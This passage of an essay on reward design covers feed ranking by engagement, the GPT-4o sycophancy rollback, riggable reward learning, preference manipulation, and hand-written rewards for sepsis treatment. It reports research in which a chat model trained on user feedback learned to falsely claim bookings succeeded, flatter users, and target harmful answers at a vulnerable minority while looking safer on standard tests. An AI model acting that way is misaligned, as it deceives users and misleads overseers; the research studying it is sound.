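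| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Users reported hardly any advantage from Twitter's engagement ranking over showing the newest tweets, and they said it chose political tweets that they wanted less. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with it. An observer who judged by time spent would conclude that users prefer the ranking, even though their answers suggest that they are nearly indifferent to it overall and worse off with the political tweets it chooses.

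Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because the feed had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce what people already believe.

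This drawback suggests that impulse does not cause everything people dislike about their feeds. If readers say on reflection that they want tweets from their own side, that preference comes at least partly from system 2. The paper contrasts this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion instead of politics. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it.

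The analysis of the third feed was exploratory, and half the feed's pool consisted of tweets already selected for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been rare. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. That rule works better, but it was the researchers' choice, not something users had asked for.

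The audit also measured reactions immediately after each tweet. Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that measured attitudes up to three months after it began, and they found no significant effect of the ranking on how hostile people felt towards the other side.

More recent work is more encouraging about stated preferences. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds. Their choices resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than a random selection did, but they still saw a similar amount of content from across the political divide. The difference from Twitter may be partly because they were choosing news stories rather than tweets from people they followed.

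People's stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48 percent of the time and a baseline feed 29 percent of the time. When participants stated their wishes through a structured manual method instead, the figures were 33 and 28 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

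### A thumbs-up for an agreeable answer

A thumbs-up can leave out a lot, even though it looks more informative than a click because it expresses deliberate approval. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published Model Spec, and liked by users. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

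The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account includes no test of the thumbs signal alone, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

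The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had tested the model first. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users' ratings despite the testers' unease.

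In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In effect, it had treated a thumbs-up as meaning "this answer was good for me", when often it meant only "I liked reading this". It made this assumption both when it put the ratings into the reward and when it used the trial to decide on the release. The trial counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was badly suited to revealing that approval was the wrong target, whereas the testers supplied a different kind of evidence. OpenAI later called the release a mistake and wrote that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

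Paid raters' judgements can also lead to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people's comparisons favour answers that accept the user's premise, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training on that reward can then amplify sycophancy. Removing the thumbs-up signal would not remove this source of the problem.

Other developers have found more mundane reasons why a thumbs-up can mislead. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), engineers who train chat models for a live product report that predicted thumbs-up ratings agreed closely with their ordinary reward model about which models were better. The ratings still failed as a direct training target:

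- Users rarely reward a clarifying question but do reward the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging pleasantries, so the predictor favoured flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, attract very different proportions of positive ratings, so the predictor could score an answer by the type of request instead of its quality.
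- The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The engineers now use the predicted ratings only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The problems they listed all concern when people press the button, and can occur even if nobody has bad preferences or a weak will.

Developers can also keep the signal and balance it with others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict whether a user will give an answer a "Love Reaction". The engineers combine it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's mixture had a similar structure and failed when the balance shifted, so somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the user's reaction.

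The timing of feedback can also determine which model gets the best ratings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI appeals most to users in a single interaction, but over time they grow to like models that are more functional. A company that collects ratings after one conversation may therefore choose a different model than a company that waits a month.

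### Rewards that the learner can rig

Waiting a month creates another problem, because the product may have changed the people who rate it by then. Button X was the simplest example of changing what an agent pursues, and an outside observer pressed it. A machine that learns its reward from people's reactions can itself have an incentive to change what those people pursue.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn a reward function while already acting to maximise it. Its main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to want, and the parent's answer determines which reward function the child learns. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who learns the banker's reward function gets 10 points and one who learns the doctor's gets 1.

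| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each decides by a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both give the same answer, which the child doesn't know | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

In the first row, a child who knows the parents' views will ask the mother in order to hear "banker", and so is choosing a reward function rather than learning one. A process is *riggable* if the agent's policy changes the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each.

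In the last row, the right career is a fact about the family, and asking either parent only reveals it. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's beliefs about its reward function R always have this form:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ, and h is the history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent's actions affect what it learns about the environment, but they don't change which reward function goes with each environment.

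The middle row is harder to judge. If the coins have made the mother say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career, but the child can't predict which career each choice will lead to. This kind of influence is harmful in another of the paper's examples. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The goal is "white wins" with probability one half whether or not the program swaps, so the process is unriggable. The program will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

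A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the career. The child in the first row still asks her and gets 9 points as a banker, instead of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 point more by either the banker's or the doctor's standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

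They also trained simple agents on a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", but the agent gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. It learned to avoid both parents and take the money, which it calculated was worth 4.9 points. By the standard either parent would have given it, this scored −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

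A feed that learns from clicks can be in the same position as the child in the first row. If showing someone outrage today makes them click on outrage next month, and the system can predict this, it can pick the taste it will later satisfy.

The proposed remedy is to base the reward on something the machine can't affect. Suppose a machine is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write the contents itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the machine on, the process is uninfluenceable again, because the machine gains nothing by tampering.

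For a chat assistant, the last version might be "give the answers this person would have approved of if they had never used the assistant". Somebody would have to work out what those answers are for a person who has used it for years. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. An engineer who wants an uninfluenceable process therefore has to get a lot right in advance and give up some ability to correct it later.

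### Which self to satisfy

Even an engineer who could predict every change in a person would have to decide which version of that person to serve. Suppose a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses this example to introduce a model in which a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the machine's actions can change.

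In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but as a believer he would score each at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 either way, and that the system shows him conspiracy theories three times. The total is −300 by his present standard and +300 by the believer's. If each showing is scored as Bob judges it at the time, the first scores −100 and the next two score +100 each, for a total of +100.

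The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose and finds a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Changing someone pays if their later approval outweighs their early objections |
| Final | The person at the end, judging everything | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even sooner |
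| Initial | The person at the start | It locks in old views, and can lead someone into a life they will hate |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop any better, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter their development | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
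| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | It is less capable, and can still choose clickbait, which works at once and costs trust later |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

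The initial objective can give a machine a reason to change someone, even though later approval doesn't count. The paper shows this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. He would dislike the life if he became one. A machine that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he scores every day of it at −10.

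Several of these objectives resemble ones already in use. A recommender that maximises total clicks over time is close to the real-time objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Standard training of chat assistants is closer to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By Carroll and colleagues' analysis, a system that looks further ahead can take into account that clickbait drives people away, but it can also use slower kinds of influence that benefit it only later. In Bob's case, the real-time total becomes positive only at the third showing. They prove for a simple class of cases that a system with a long enough horizon will change a person if the changed person would give a higher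 average reward than the unchanged person ever could. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would therefore discourage flattery that people tire of, but not flattery they come to depend on.

The rewards don't determine whether the present Bob or the believer is right, though most readers will feel sure that the present Bob is. If the system were instead introducing Bob to classical music, which he hated until he knew it well, the rewards could be exactly the same, and many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct objective may not be identifiable from the formal structure of such a problem.

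Later proposals try to share authority among a person's selves or to limit how fast one self replaces another. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should weigh the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. A system that learns only from someone's history gives all the weight to past selves. Pettigrew's approach avoids that extreme but requires someone to set the weights.

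*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences away from how they would have developed under a baseline policy. This would rule out sudden conversions like Bob's, but it would also slow a good teacher. The paper acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. A cruder rule would be to follow whatever people say most recently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) objects that only some changes should count. If someone's later answers reflect more careful thought, a machine should follow them, but if the person has stopped considering all the information, it may do better to keep the earlier ones.

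Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves. A friend may be doing well enough whether they refuse to order the burger or order it after a short argument.

### Training on simulated users

These arguments predict that a system trained on people's approval will influence them if it can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. The simulated users asked for emotional support, advice about risky choices, help with bookings, or answers to political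 questions.

The researchers deliberately made the feedback exploitable, for example by having users approve of answers that encouraged a harmful plan. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such answers. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A thumbs-up in these conversations measured whether users believed they had a ticket, and they couldn't immediately tell if that belief was false.

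In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users exploitable. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and behaved badly only with them. A company that looked at average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Paid raters offer some protection, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

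The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the emotional-support setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking case, the model stopped lying and subtly steered users away from booking.

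The experiments show what training does when some people reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many people would. No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes situations.

The simulated minority were described to the model as gullible or overdependent, but other people may be susceptible too. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, participants who could recognise overt sycophancy were still drawn to it. One of them warned the others about the tricks that keep people talking. Such a person might complain about flattery in a survey and still give a flattering answer a thumbs-up.

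## A reward written by hand: treating sepsis

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to plan treatment in intensive care usually write the reward themselves, as a formula. This avoids the problem engineers face when they learn a reward from clicks and have to guess what a click means. Anyone can read the formula, but the researchers still have to decide what numbers to put in it.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment. Doctors set a target for average blood pressure, usually above 65 mmHg, and give fluids through a drip until the fluids stop helping, then add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. More than 40 percent of patients who need vasopressors because of septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still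 disagree about how best to balance fluids and vasopressors.

### Learning doses from hospital records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known system, the AI Clinician, in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A program can't experiment on patients, so they used the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital:

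1. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, and assigned the patient's measurements at each step to one of 750 states.
2. They sorted the treatments into 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
3. They counted how often each action led from one state to another.
4. They set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, then calculated the policy with the highest expected total.

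The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In records from 128 other hospitals, doctors gave patients vasopressors 17 percent of the time, while the AI Clinician recommended them 30 percent of the time.

The counts in the third step can be misleading no matter which reward is used. If doctors give vasopressors mainly to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, the drugs will seem more harmful in the records than they are.

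### What each reward counts as good

Researchers have trained similar systems with quite different rewards.

| Reward | What it counts as good | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day survival | Being alive on day 90 | The survivor's condition, and later deaths |
| In-hospital survival | Leaving hospital alive | The survivor's condition, and deaths after discharge |
| Organ-failure and lactate scores, plus survival | Improving scores, and leaving intensive care alive | Harm that the scores miss, and later deaths |
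| Predicted mortality | A lower estimated risk of death | What actually happens to the patient |

The 90-day reward suits patients who want to survive above all else. It gives the same 100 points for someone who recovers fully and someone who will need dialysis for life. Komorowski and colleagues also excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. If they had included these patients, the program would have counted a decision to let someone die in comfort as a failed attempt to save them. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the system cannot guide care for patients who want comfort more than survival.

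In-hospital survival is easier to record, and *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used it as the reward. In the Boston data, 7.4 percent of patients died in intensive care, 11.3 percent in hospital and 18.9 percent within 90 days. About one patient in 13 therefore left hospital alive but died by day 90, and an in-hospital reward would count each of them as a success. The program controls only two treatments and can't discharge anyone early, but the reward doesn't penalize it for choosing a dose whose harm appears after discharge. This reward serves the interests of a hospital held responsible for deaths on its own wards better than it serves the interests of patients.

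Survival gives the program only one signal per patient, at the end. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added rewards along the way. They used the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. At each four-hour step, the reward is

−0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

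with a further −0.025 if SOFA stays the same and above zero. The function tanh keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2. At the end, the patient scores +15 for surviving intensive care and −15 for dying there. Raghu and colleagues kept the step rewards small so that they wouldn't outweigh survival.

Under these weights, a rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar formula but deducts a full point for each point of SOFA, so the same rise in lactate equals only a 1.5-point rise in SOFA. It also raises the final reward to ±25. The two formulas use the same measurements, but the second gives organ failure eight times as much weight relative to lactate.

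The cap on lactate means that the formula rewards a sudden rise followed by a gradual fall. Without the cap, changes in lactate would cancel along a path, much as they do in potential shaping, and a patient whose lactate returned to its starting level would gain nothing. With it, a sudden rise of 4 mmol/L subtracts 2 points, but four later falls of 1 mmol/L add 1.5 points each, so the patient returns to the starting level with about 4 extra points, before discounting. Doctors would have to judge whether any combination of fluids and vasopressors could produce this pattern.

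Peng and colleagues instead rewarded improvements in a patient's predicted chances. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, adopted a version based on the risk f of dying within 30 days:

reward = log(f / (1 − f)) now − log(f / (1 − f)) at the next step

This reward can favour the deadlier treatment, even though it looks like a close substitute for survival. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent risk of death. Treatment A always reduces the risk to 30 percent, while treatment B is equally likely to reduce it to 1 percent or raise it to 90 percent. About 30 in 100 patients would die with A and 45 or 46 with B. Yet if the record ends after this step, A earns 0.85 points and B earns 1.20 on average, because the formula gives a very large reward for making a small risk even smaller. The reward suits a patient who would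 accept a higher overall risk of death for a chance of near-certain safety, and few patients have asked for that trade.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also points out that the predictions, which come from patients whom doctors treated in the usual way, may be wrong for patients on a new policy. The paper notes that this reward lacks the guarantee that makes potential shaping harmless.

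### What happens when the reward changes

Lu and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by using different rewards to train programs on data from 7,956 patients. They compared the predicted-mortality reward with a long-term reward based on how long patients lived after admission and their SOFA score at the end of the stay. A constant C set the balance between the two measures, so that only survival time mattered when C was large, but the final SOFA score mattered a lot for patients who lived more than a year when C was small.

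For every value of C, the long-term reward led the program to recommend high fluid doses more often than the short-term one did. With C at 100, the program recommended the maximum dose 40 percent of the time. The policies also varied considerably with C. The AI Clinician, whose reward was also long-term, had recommended less fluid than doctors gave, so rewarding long-term survival doesn't by itself determine whether a program recommends more fluid or less.

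The comparison is imperfect. Lu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps with the long-term rewards, instead of 100,000, and used a different criterion to pick the best of five runs. The runs with long-term rewards also differed more from each other than the runs with the short-term reward did.

Choices unrelated to values also had large effects. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the patient's state, recommended vasopressor doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and fluid doses by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. Using four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps increased vasopressor use by 40 percent. Changing only the random numbers at the start of training produced policies that had similar estimated values but used vasopressors quite differently. The programs did consistently depart from doctors' practice in some ways. With the short-term reward, for example, they were five to seven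 times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with mild organ failure.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) made a smaller change to the AI Clinician's reward. They defined four kinds of unsafe decision, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and deducted 30 points for each, a figure they found by trial and error.

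| Who decides | Unsafe decisions, out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| AI Clinician with penalties | 18,929 |

The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, but the penalties removed only about 6 percent of the original system's unsafe recommendations. The program will still choose a penalised action whenever the expected reward outweighs the penalty. If an action should never happen, it is safer to remove it from the program's options.

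Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes. When average blood pressure fell below 55 mmHg, doctors made the "unsafe" choice 54 percent of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the penalty trains the program to avoid a choice that was reasonable for those patients.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties barely reduced performance, because the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' policy scored 0. These numbers are hard to believe. If survival still earns 100 points and death −100, a value of 99.5 implies that about one patient in 400 dies. A value of 0 implies that half die, but in the 2018 data fewer than one in five patients died within 90 days.

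### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Doubts about such estimates began soon after the 2018 paper. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the 500 models built for the earlier paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did.

Researchers score a policy that nobody has followed by giving the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as it recommends. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the only patients who received no drugs were the healthiest. They argued that this can't explain the AI Clinician's score, since the program recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their reply explains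 the odd result, but it also confirms that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score. Jeter and colleagues suspected a subtler form of the same bias, in which a program gains by acting differently from doctors in hard cases, because the deaths in those cases then hardly count against it. The AI Clinician's higher doses don't rule that out.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. They argued that fluids and vasopressors treat low blood pressure over minutes or hours, so a program rewarded only for 90-day survival can't learn the link between the drugs and blood pressure. It might even give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials have found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. They chose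 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients".

I think Komorowski and colleagues are right that a target such as 65 mmHg shouldn't define success, since blood pressure is only a means. But Jeter and colleagues have a point that a single reward at the end makes it hard to learn which of many doses helped. Potential shaping could in principle address both concerns by rewarding better blood pressure early and taking the bonus back later. *TECM* (2025), a paper on using the blood thinner heparin in sepsis, again argues that rewards based only on the final result aren't enough.

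Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the AI Clinician is weaker evidence. They showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while their program recommended no treatment. However, they had trained their own program, using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and that the example was a single hand-picked patient. They accepted that their own four-hour steps were coarse, and stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, not a device ready for use on patients.

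How well a treatment system appears to perform can depend heavily on which patients are treated and how success is measured. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a more recent system's recommendations using the records of 6,928 patients. Their score combined survival to discharge with changes in the severity of illness. The system scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors overall but 2.98 points lower among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, although the difference in that group could be due to chance.

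They then gave six complex cases to 228 critical-care physicians and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Physicians without advice chose a treatment the experts considered optimal 47 percent of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 32 percent of the time, yet physicians who saw the recommendation chose optimally 56 percent of the time. They often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it. The gain over physicians without advice wasn't statistically significant, and the study measured expert ratings rather than patient outcomes. Still, the result suggests that a policy's own score may be a poor guide to how patients would fare once doctors can adapt its advice.

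Physicians given no advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* had suggested inferring a better reward from doctors' behaviour. With this much disagreement, a researcher who tried that would first have to decide which doctors to learn from.

### Weights found by trial and error

Setting a number by trial and error, as Festor and colleagues did, is common. Raghu and colleagues also tried several sets of weights before settling on theirs, and the weights in the 2022 paper with the different exchange rate were chosen the same way. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) write that even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error, citing two 2023 studies, one by Knox and colleagues on autonomous driving and one by Booth and colleagues. They add that the resulting rewards still have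 redundant terms, loopholes and preferences that don't match people's own.

Tuning the weights by trial and error also limits what we can learn from the policy. A designer who adjusts the weights until the recommendations look sensible uses their own idea of sensible treatment as the standard. That the final policy matches this idea is poor evidence that the idea was right, because the designer would have kept adjusting the weights if it hadn't.

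Hand-set weights are also common outside sepsis. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which concerns fluids and vasopressors during surgery, gives a reward of +15 if the patient avoids kidney injury for three days, −15 if not, and −1.75 for each step with low blood pressure. The 30-point difference between the two outcomes equals about 17 steps of low pressure, and a surgeon could reasonably ask why it should be 17 rather than 5 or 50.

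In the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (September 2026), Zhao argues that such weights contain judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, so researchers should make sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis, not a minor check. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, Zhao sees a problem with how the researchers specified the goal and says they shouldn't simply pick one of the policies. Zhao also asks researchers to record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may trade away.

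This is good advice, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should also repeat the training several times with each reward. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of different random numbers for a disagreement about values.

### Starting from objectives

Shi and Knox propose a more orderly way to write a reward. The designer lists everything the task should achieve, then keeps asking why each item matters until reaching goals that matter in themselves. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". In sepsis, "keep blood pressure above 65" might become "survive" and "avoid lasting organ damage".

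The designer then picks something measurable for each goal. The designer also has to supply a diagram of causes and effects, which an algorithm uses to find the cheapest set of measurements that covers the goals. These measurements are still proxies. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure for avoiding collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on it.

Finally, a person compares invented outcomes to set the weights. Suppose one policy saves 80 of 100 patients but leaves 20 of them on permanent dialysis, while another saves 78 and leaves 5 on dialysis. Someone who prefers the second policy considers 15 cases of dialysis worse than two deaths, so they weigh one death as less than 7.5 cases. The next question might compare one death with four cases. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining weights, so the designer needs few questions.

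This makes the exchange rate explicit before training begins, whereas readers of Raghu and colleagues have to work it out from the formula. The doctor answers only questions that earlier answers leave open, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means nobody would notice a careless answer.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) automates more of the process. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. Together they produce a short list of measurable features and write code to calculate each one. The method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, and a person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair. A standard fitting method calculates the feature weights from these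 choices.

The researchers tested the method on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for diabetes and motorway driving. Its rewards matched the intended reward's ranking of outcomes more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Asking the model directly often worked no better with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward than with none. But the intended reward was known in these tests, and it wouldn't be in a hospital.

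With either method, a critic can object to a particular goal, measurement or weight. Both produce a weighted sum, so a designer who wants to forbid an action outright has to do so separately. Neither can give weight to something that nobody listed. If the list for sepsis omits whether patients can live at home afterwards, no number of comparisons will add it. Patients, relatives, doctors and hospital managers might also answer the dialysis question differently, so the designer has to choose whom to ask.

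## Whether there is a true reward for a proxy to miss

A critic who complains that a sepsis reward ignores life on dialysis is comparing the reward with something else, perhaps what patients want or what is good for them. People usually state Goodhart's law as a comparison of this kind, between a proxy, U, and a true value, V, and so assume that V exists.

*Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner's series of posts about machines that learn human values, begins with the example of a school. Its administrators want students to get a general education, and they have a 100-question test whose scores correlate with how much students know. If they do everything they can to raise scores, they will end up teaching the 100 answers and nothing else. U is the test score and V is a general education, which students taught only those answers clearly haven't had.

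Now suppose two schools have dropped the test. Students at one know a lot but rarely argue about it, while students at the other know little but argue about it well. It is much less obvious which school comes closer to V, or whether the question has an answer.

### A value that exists and is hard to find

A realist thinks there is a right answer about the two schools, whether or not anyone finds it. Moral realists hold that some things are good whatever people believe about them. This makes sense of moral mistakes, since people who thought that girls needed no education were wrong in the same way as someone who gets the distance to the Moon wrong. Realists about preference make a psychological claim, that people want definite things and can be wrong about what they want. A father may insist that he only wants his daughter to get good marks, then feel dismayed when she gets them and never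 opens a book again. It is natural to say that he has discovered what he wanted all along.

These two kinds of realist may have different values in mind, since what the father wants may not be good for his daughter. So someone who says a proxy misses the true value still has to say which value they mean.

Armstrong argues in *Learning values, or defining them?* that even if moral realists are right, thinking about a true reward is misleading, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of it and it is hard to make a method converge on something undefined. The history of the thermometer suggests that this is too pessimistic. People improved thermometers for some two centuries before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature. They could do this because different thermometers largely agreed, and when they didn't, experiments could often show which one was at fault. A realist can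 hope for the same with values. So far, though, clicks, stated wishes and later regrets often conflict, and no experiment has shown which of them is inaccurate.

Formal work usually assumes that a true reward exists. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write that it is often appropriate to treat a reward function as a proxy for the true objective rather than its definition, because nobody can capture a complex task perfectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove results from this assumption in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give the designer a true reward, r*, that scores every possible outcome. A machine that knows its environment perfectly maximises a proxy, and they ask how much information about r* the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

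In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The machine can bring about only the outcomes in one group, but the designer doesn't know which group when choosing the proxy, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in many of them. By their formula, the proxy needs about 4 bits of information per group, or 4 million bits in all, for the machine to reach a safe outcome at least half the time. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Incompetent machines are much safer in their model; a robot with an untrained controller, for example, just falls over.

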